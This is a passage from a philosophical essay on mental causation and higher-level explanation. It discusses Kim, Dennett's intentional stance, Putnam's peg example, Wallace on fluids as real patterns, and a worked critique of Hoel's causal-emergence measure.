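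Russo (2016), in *Kim's dilemma*, denies that mental causation is productive. He appeals to double prevention, in which one event stops something that would otherwise have prevented the effect. Muscles work partly this way. A nerve signal releases calcium inside the muscle, which removes a block keeping two kinds of protein apart. The muscle then contracts using energy it already had. If a cause must supply the energy for its effect, the signals from Ann's brain did not cause her arm to move either.

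Kim could answer that each step in the muscle still has some physical process behind it, so production happens at the smallest scale. But then only particles produce anything, and neurons have no advantage over beliefs. Kim wanted an account of how people act, and it is hard to see why agency should require beliefs to do something that nerve signals don't.

Zhang accepts that higher-level states have no productive powers beyond those of their physical bases. He thinks the remaining question is whether a lower-level account could replace a higher-level one without losing any of its explanations. He illustrates this with an invented experiment in which people make more slow errors when they have to do a second task at the same time. Two neural models predict the results for an easy stimulus as follows.

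| | Fast and right | Fast and wrong | Slow and right | Slow and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, easy second task | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Model 1, hard second task | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2, easy second task | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Model 2, hard second task | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |

In the first model, a signal either gets through the brain and produces a fast, correct response, or fails and leads to a slow guess. The harder second task makes failure more likely. Both models predict the same shares of errors and fast responses in each condition. But only the first explains why slow errors become more common, since the second predicts no slow errors.

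If independent evidence supported the first model, Zhang would let it replace the psychological explanation of the slow errors. This concedes a lot to Kim, but it doesn't show that the second task's demands made no difference. The first model works for any brain in which signals get through equally often, however the neurons are arranged. It can replace the higher-level explanation without loss only if it also leaves out most of the physical detail.

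## Could an ideal physicist do without higher-level explanations?

Zhang's neural model could replace the psychological explanation only by leaving out most of the physical detail. Nozick's Martians keep all of that detail, and if they know where every particle is and can calculate without limit, they may have no use for explanations that mention attention, fluids or beliefs.

People who call higher-level description indispensable may mean any of four things:

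1. Human beings cannot in practice predict and explain what they need to without it.
2. No predictor that the laws of physics allow could do so without it.
3. Someone with complete physical knowledge and unlimited computing power would still lack some true explanations without it.
4. Nobody could have the concept of an agent without it.

An argument for one of these may not support the others. Suppose a child can work out which months have 31 days only by counting along her knuckles. She needs her knuckles, but they explain nothing about the calendar, and other people can do without them. If talk of beliefs were like that, it would be indispensable only in practice.

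### What Dennett's texts support

Dennett held that we need the intentional stance in practice. In *True Believers*, he asked why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college invent and award its own degrees whenever it liked. The answer is a long story about what people would have reason to do, and what reasons this would give to others. Almost anyone can tell the story, and most people would agree on the main points. He allowed that we may one day have other ways to predict behaviour, but thought the intentional stance was the only one we all know now.

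Dennett came close to a claim about every possible predictor when he wrote that no "imaginable practical extension of physics or biology" would predict the effects of the secretary of state's confession. But the word "practical" limits this claim, and in the same paper he called it a dogma of the physical sciences that the physical stance always works in principle. He also granted, in his reply to Nozick, that the Martians could predict everything.

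Dennett could have refused to grant that the Martians can predict everything from physics. Suppose they are in New York on Monday and want to know exactly what the stock ticker will print on Wednesday. A flash of radiation that is now two light-days away will arrive on Wednesday and might disturb a circuit at the exchange. The Martians can't detect the flash before it arrives, because no signal travels faster than light. They would also have trouble storing their data. It takes six numbers to give an atom's position and velocity, so a memory that stored one number in each atom would need six times as many atoms as the system it described.

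So probably no physically possible predictor could make perfect predictions from particles, a limit that Ladyman and Ross built into their condition against redundant patterns. But such a predictor might not need the intentional stance, because it might use some other shortcut that no human has thought of. It would also be odd if whether Ann has beliefs depended on the speed of light.

According to the philosopher of physics David Wallace in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), Dennett claimed in *The Intentional Stance* that alien super-scientists who could predict a human being atom by atom would still miss something explanatory if they did not know that the intentional stance allowed much simpler predictions. This is not a strong argument on its own, because an easier method of prediction need not explain anything. The two black boxes are a better example, because the scientists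 could predict each flash of the red light without knowing what the strings that caused it had in common.

Dennett also supported a version of the claim about the concept of an agent, since he thought the Martians could not avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. But they might have the concept without needing it to explain what Ann does. Whether they would need it depends on what makes an explanation good.

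### A peg, two holes and a flask

Hilary Putnam gave an example in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

A physicist with unlimited computing power could treat the peg as a lattice of atoms, calculate every path it might take, and find that some paths lead through the square hole and none through the round one. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a terrible one. A good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, the square hole is big enough, and the round hole is too small.

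To get through a hole, the peg must at some moment have its centre level with the surface of the board. Any flat slice through the centre of a cube is at least as large as one of its faces, which here is 0.88 square inches. The round hole has an area of only 0.79 square inches, so the peg cannot pass through it by any path. This argument would still hold if matter were continuous rather than made of atoms.

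Someone persuaded by Kim might object that the peg's size did nothing, because the repulsion between a few atoms near its corners and a few at the edge of the hole was enough to stop the peg. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's answer in *Program Explanation* (1990) accepts this, but distinguishes a property that produces an effect from one that ensures that something or other will produce it.

Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke the first bond. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough, although the temperature itself did not strike the glass. If the first molecule had missed, another would have broken a bond soon afterwards. Jackson and Pettit compared a property like temperature to a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen although electrical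 processes in the machine cause them. They called an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation.

On this view, Ann's neurons move her arm, while her belief and her desire to stay dry ensure that some suitable neural state will move it. This is a weaker claim than that beliefs are causes proportional to their effects, and it could be true even if Kim were right about what produces what.

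Leaving out detail improves an explanation, however, only if the detail made no difference to the result. "The water boiled or somebody hit the flask with a hammer" also ensures that the flask will crack, and it covers more cases than "the water boiled". But it is a worse explanation, because the hammer is irrelevant to this flask and the two halves of the statement have nothing in common except their result.

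### The same information and more

A reductionist can reply that the ideal physicist already has all this. Anyone who knows the position of every atom in the peg can work out its size, and also knows a great deal that Putnam leaves out. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this the "null hypothesis" of reductionism, on which higher-level descriptions are useful only because our computing power is limited, since the physical description contains all the information and compressing it can't add any.

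The usual answer is that nobody can tell from a list of atoms which of them are irrelevant. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. In theory we could predict the reading from all the particles in the room. But only the room's temperature was necessary for the reading, not the particles' exact arrangement, because many other arrangements would have produced the same one.

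The physicist could also find out what was necessary by calculating variations, as the Martians could with the stockbroker's order. She would discover that only size and rigidity affect whether a cubical peg goes through. As the reductionist says, she needs no information from outside physics to do this, but in doing so she would work out Putnam's explanation. She might need a million pages to express "rigid" in terms of particles, but she would still be grouping together physically different pegs that get stuck for the same reason.

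The ideal physicist therefore doesn't need the vocabulary of higher-level explanations, or anyone to teach her those explanations. But if she never separates the relevant details from the irrelevant ones, she can predict that the peg will stick without knowing what that result depends on.

Which details are irrelevant depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain why the peg scratched the board, the hardness of its material matters, although it made no difference to whether the peg fitted. As with Sophie's pecking, the answer to a question doesn't depend on the interests that led us to ask it.

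### A fluid in a box

Nobody bothers to derive the behaviour of a peg from its atoms, but physicists have done much of this work for fluids. Wallace therefore treats fluids as a test for any account of how higher and lower levels relate.

His example is a sealed box a few centimetres across that contains chlorine gas, water or molten iron. At one level, the box contains about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, which obey Newton's laws and exert forces on their neighbours. A complete description takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers, which would fill some 48 trillion one-terabyte drives at eight bytes each. At the other level, the box contains a continuous fluid. We describe how its density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place, and use the Navier–Stokes equation to predict how they will change.

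Physicists can derive this equation from the behaviour of the atoms. They also know in principle how to calculate quantities such as viscosity, which measures how strongly a fluid resists flowing. In many cases, most completely for thin gases, they have done the calculations, and the results match experiments. Wallace thinks this rules out treating the two theories as separate sciences with unconnected subjects.

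He also doubts that the fluid is just all the atoms taken together. The atoms are scattered points in empty space, while the fluid of the theory is continuous. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to the broadest and smoothest variations in how the particles are distributed, and such a variation is not a collection of particles.

Anyone who believes only in the bottom level would have to be an instrumentalist about everything in every well-tested theory. If "fluid" is just a convenient way of talking about atoms, then by the same reasoning "atom" is just a convenient way of talking about something more fundamental. The theory of atoms is based on a theory of subatomic particles, which is based on quantum field theories, and even the Standard Model is an approximation to something physicists do not yet know.

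Wallace instead proposes a principle he calls Dennett's Criterion. Large-scale objects are patterns, and whether one is real depends on how well we can predict and explain with theories that include it. By this standard, fluids are real, and so are phonons, which physicists use to describe a crystal's vibrations as if they were a gas of sound particles.

The flow of a fluid past a wire shows what kind of explanation we would lose without fluids. When the flow is slow, it closes up smoothly behind the wire. When it is faster, whirlpools break away from alternate sides. The change depends on the Reynolds number,

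speed × thickness of the wire × density ÷ viscosity,

and it comes at a value of about 47 in both water and air. For a wire one millimetre thick at room temperature, this means a speed of about 5 centimetres per second in water and 70 in air. Someone who tracked every atom could predict both results. To explain why they occur at the same Reynolds number, she would have to ignore almost everything that distinguishes water from air.

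Wallace writes that without fluid dynamics some features of these systems would be impossible to calculate in practice and inexplicable in principle. This is consistent with the fact that physicists can derive fluid dynamics from the behavior of atoms, because a physicist who derives the Navier–Stokes equation then has fluid dynamics and has not shown that she can do without it.

### What does the word "real" add?

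Wallace is not satisfied with the criterion as it stands. When we divide patterns into real ones and mere ones, we are already talking about both, so in a sense they all exist. He asks what we add by calling some real. The label does not seem useful in itself, because a physicist who uses fluid dynamics and calls fluids real does nothing different from one who uses it without the label.

Perhaps we should adopt a rule, such as that a fluid exists if and only if atoms are arranged in the right way and we can predict and explain more by supposing that there is a fluid. But if this is only a rule about useful ways of talking, we are close to instrumentalism again. If it is meant as a truth about the world, it is unclear how we could know it. It is also unclear how to settle disagreements between people who prefer different rules, such as Wallace, who requires explanatory power, and Ladyman and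 Ross, who require compression.

His answer starts from the fact that physicists describe the world mainly in mathematics, which leaves open some questions that seem to need an answer when we use words. For example, we could say that density is the basic property of a fluid and that mass is density added up over a region. Or we could say that mass is basic and that density is mass divided by volume in smaller and smaller regions. These sound like different accounts of what a fluid is, but the mathematics is the same, and physicists care at most about which is more convenient.

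Wallace concludes that saying what objects there are is a secondary task. We begin with a mathematical theory that represents the world successfully, and then look for the most helpful way to put it into words. Two conditions make it true that the box contains a fluid. The atoms approximately satisfy the Navier–Stokes equation, which is a mathematical fact that does not depend on anyone's purposes, and talking about a fluid is the most helpful way to put that equation into words at this scale. The same two kinds of condition make it true that there are atoms at a smaller scale. So to call fluids real is to say that they exist in the same way as atoms do, not to give them an extra property.

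He then applies this to belief, which he describes as "throwing caution to the wind". The intentional stance gives a fairly reliable account of what people do, and that account is most helpfully expressed in terms of beliefs, so people have beliefs. If beliefs do not really exist, he argues, then neither do fluids, atoms or, most likely, space and time.

The argument is weaker for beliefs than for fluids, because we can't yet point to a mathematical fact about neurons that does for belief what the derivation of the Navier–Stokes equation does for fluids. Wallace himself says that we have at most fragments of a reduction of thinking to physics, and that theories outside physics depend too deeply on ordinary language for us to treat them as mathematics put into words.

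We have evidence that the intentional stance works, and we know something about when it fails, for example after brain damage. Engineers were once in a similar position with fluids. Physicists wrote down the Navier–Stokes equation in the first half of the nineteenth century, long before anyone could derive it from atoms, and people had good reason to believe in water all along.

### Can we measure the advantage?

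Dennett's Criterion depends on explanatory power, which Wallace does not try to measure. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), by Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposes a way to measure it. They accept that the lower level completely fixes the higher one, but argue that a higher-level description can sometimes score better on a measure of causation called effective information. They call this causal emergence.

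To calculate effective information, we imagine putting a system into each of its possible states equally often. We then work out how many bits of information the starting state gives us about the next state:

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty that remains once we know the starting state.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three with probability 1/3 each, so it may stay where it is. Once in state 4, it always stays there.

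If we start in each state a quarter of the time, each state is also equally likely to come next, so our uncertainty is 2 bits. If we know that the system started in one of the first three states, we still have log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average is 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore

2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We group states 1, 2 and 3 together as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we start in A half the time and in B half the time, we can predict the next state exactly from the starting one, so the effective information is 1 bit, which is more than the four-state description has.

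Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes Hoel as saying that causal emergence makes the description of someone as an agent "really real". That claim would be an excellent reply to Nozick if the Martians' complete description captured less causation than ours.

But the two scores come from different experiments. The first starts in A three quarters of the time and the second half the time. To match the second, we can give states 1, 2 and 3 a weight of 1/6 each and state 4 a weight of 1/2. Our uncertainty about the next of the four states is then 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remains once we know the starting state, so the detailed description also scores 1 bit. Alternatively, we can match the first by starting the summary in A three quarters of the time.

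| Share of trials that start in A | Detailed description | Two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel and colleagues compare the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this kind of result as a normalisation issue. If the weights match, the detailed description can never do worse, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to. Hoel wrote a response, and in *A primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Aaronson stood by his criticism.

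Our summary does exactly as well as the detailed description in both rows, although it distinguishes only two states instead of four. If we had grouped state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, the summary would have scored only 0.08 bits. In that case the weights match from the start, since each group contains two states. So the measure can distinguish a good grouping from a bad one, and the result does not depend on who does the grouping.

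### Which weights should we use?

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the argument that equal weights are the most reasonable choice when we have no prior information. But that doesn't tell us whether to weight the four states equally or the two groups. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives each group equal weight and divides that weight evenly among the group's states. In our example, the states then have weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and the detailed description scores a full bit.

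Hoel offers a different defence, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy telephone line has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, and a good code makes full use of that capacity. In the four-state system the capacity is 1 bit per step. Someone who sends messages using all four states will make many errors, but using only A and B will produce none. Hoel thinks higher-level descriptions reduce our uncertainty about causes in the same way that error-correcting codes reduce noise.

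This explains well why an experimenter would choose the summary, but it does not show that the detailed description lacks the capacity. An engineer who knows all four states can use the same code by sending state 1 for A and state 4 for B.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, in *Causal Emergence* (2022), also object that the equal weights come from outside the system under study. They add that interventions on Hoel's higher-level variables can be ambiguous. For example, a doctor who raises a patient's total cholesterol may raise either of two kinds, which affect the heart differently, so "raise total cholesterol" does not have one definite effect. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 avoids this problem because they all lead to the same results. But Hoel's method also allows groups whose members behave differently, and averages over them.

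In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that effective information gives us better causal explanations but no new causal powers, because every intervention on the higher level is also an intervention on the lower one. He recommends treating causal emergence as a way to find real patterns in Ladyman and Ross's sense. This fits the example well, since the summary is shorter than the detailed description and supports the same predictions about A and B.

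### The revised theory

In his 2026 paper, Hoel accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on equal weights, although he recommends them. He argues that without them, we would have to weight a light switch and a bulb by the number of atoms in each before we could measure how one affects the other. That is a good reason to test "on" and "off" equally often. But when we compare the switch with its atoms, we can use the same trials for both.

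The new theory uses two ingredients, how reliably a cause leads to its effect and how far the effect depends on that particular cause. In one version, the score equals the effective information divided by the largest value it could have with that number of states. The largest value is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits for the detailed description and log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit for the summary. With matching weights that start in A half the time, the scores are

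1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 for the detailed description and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for the summary.

The summary now does better even though the weights match, because every distinction it makes affects what happens next. The detailed description also distinguishes between states 1, 2 and 3, which makes no difference to what happens next. This is a real advantage, the same one Putnam's explanation has over a list of atoms. Hoel goes further and calls the difference a causal contribution of the higher level. The arithmetic does not support that, because both descriptions still provide exactly 1 bit of information about what happens next.

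*Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence also appears with more than a dozen other measures of causation, so the result depends less on one formula. However, the paper attributes this agreement to the measures all depending on the same two ingredients, so they are not independent evidence.

Other researchers have changed the method for choosing the higher level. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) argues that in systems whose parts interact locally, effective information is greatest at an intermediate scale, and describes the measure as centred on an outside experimenter. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original method chose the grouping with the highest effective information, and later work also requires the higher-level states to predict the lower-level ones to a certain accuracy. Our summary meets this requirement as well as any description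 could, because even someone who knows that the system is in state 2, rather than just in A, can't say which of the three states will come next.

Hoel's theory helps least with the Martians Nozick imagined. Hoel grants that causal emergence disappears if every lower-level state has exactly one possible successor and no two states lead to the same one. The lower-level description then gets a perfect score, so no higher-level description can beat it. He replies that even if all our uncertainty were due to ignorance, this could happen only in a model of the entire universe. Nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so causal talk would no longer apply. That may be right, but it gives the Martians no reason to prefer a higher-level description.

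An ideal physicist would have such a reason in the Game of Life. Its rule is deterministic, but different grids can lead to the same next grid. For example, a grid with a single cell on and a grid with none on both have every cell off at the next tick. Hoel's 2016 paper describes a deterministic network of six simple logic gates in which the best summary scores 3 bits and the complete description only 2.43. In systems like these, someone who knew everything could still find causal emergence.

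Newton's laws do not merge states in this way, because they let us calculate past states as well as future ones. If Wallace's box were completely isolated, the atomic description would get a perfect score on Hoel's measure, so the fluid description could not score higher. But whirlpools would still form at the same Reynolds number in water and in air, and a physicist explaining this would still have to leave out the atoms' exact positions.
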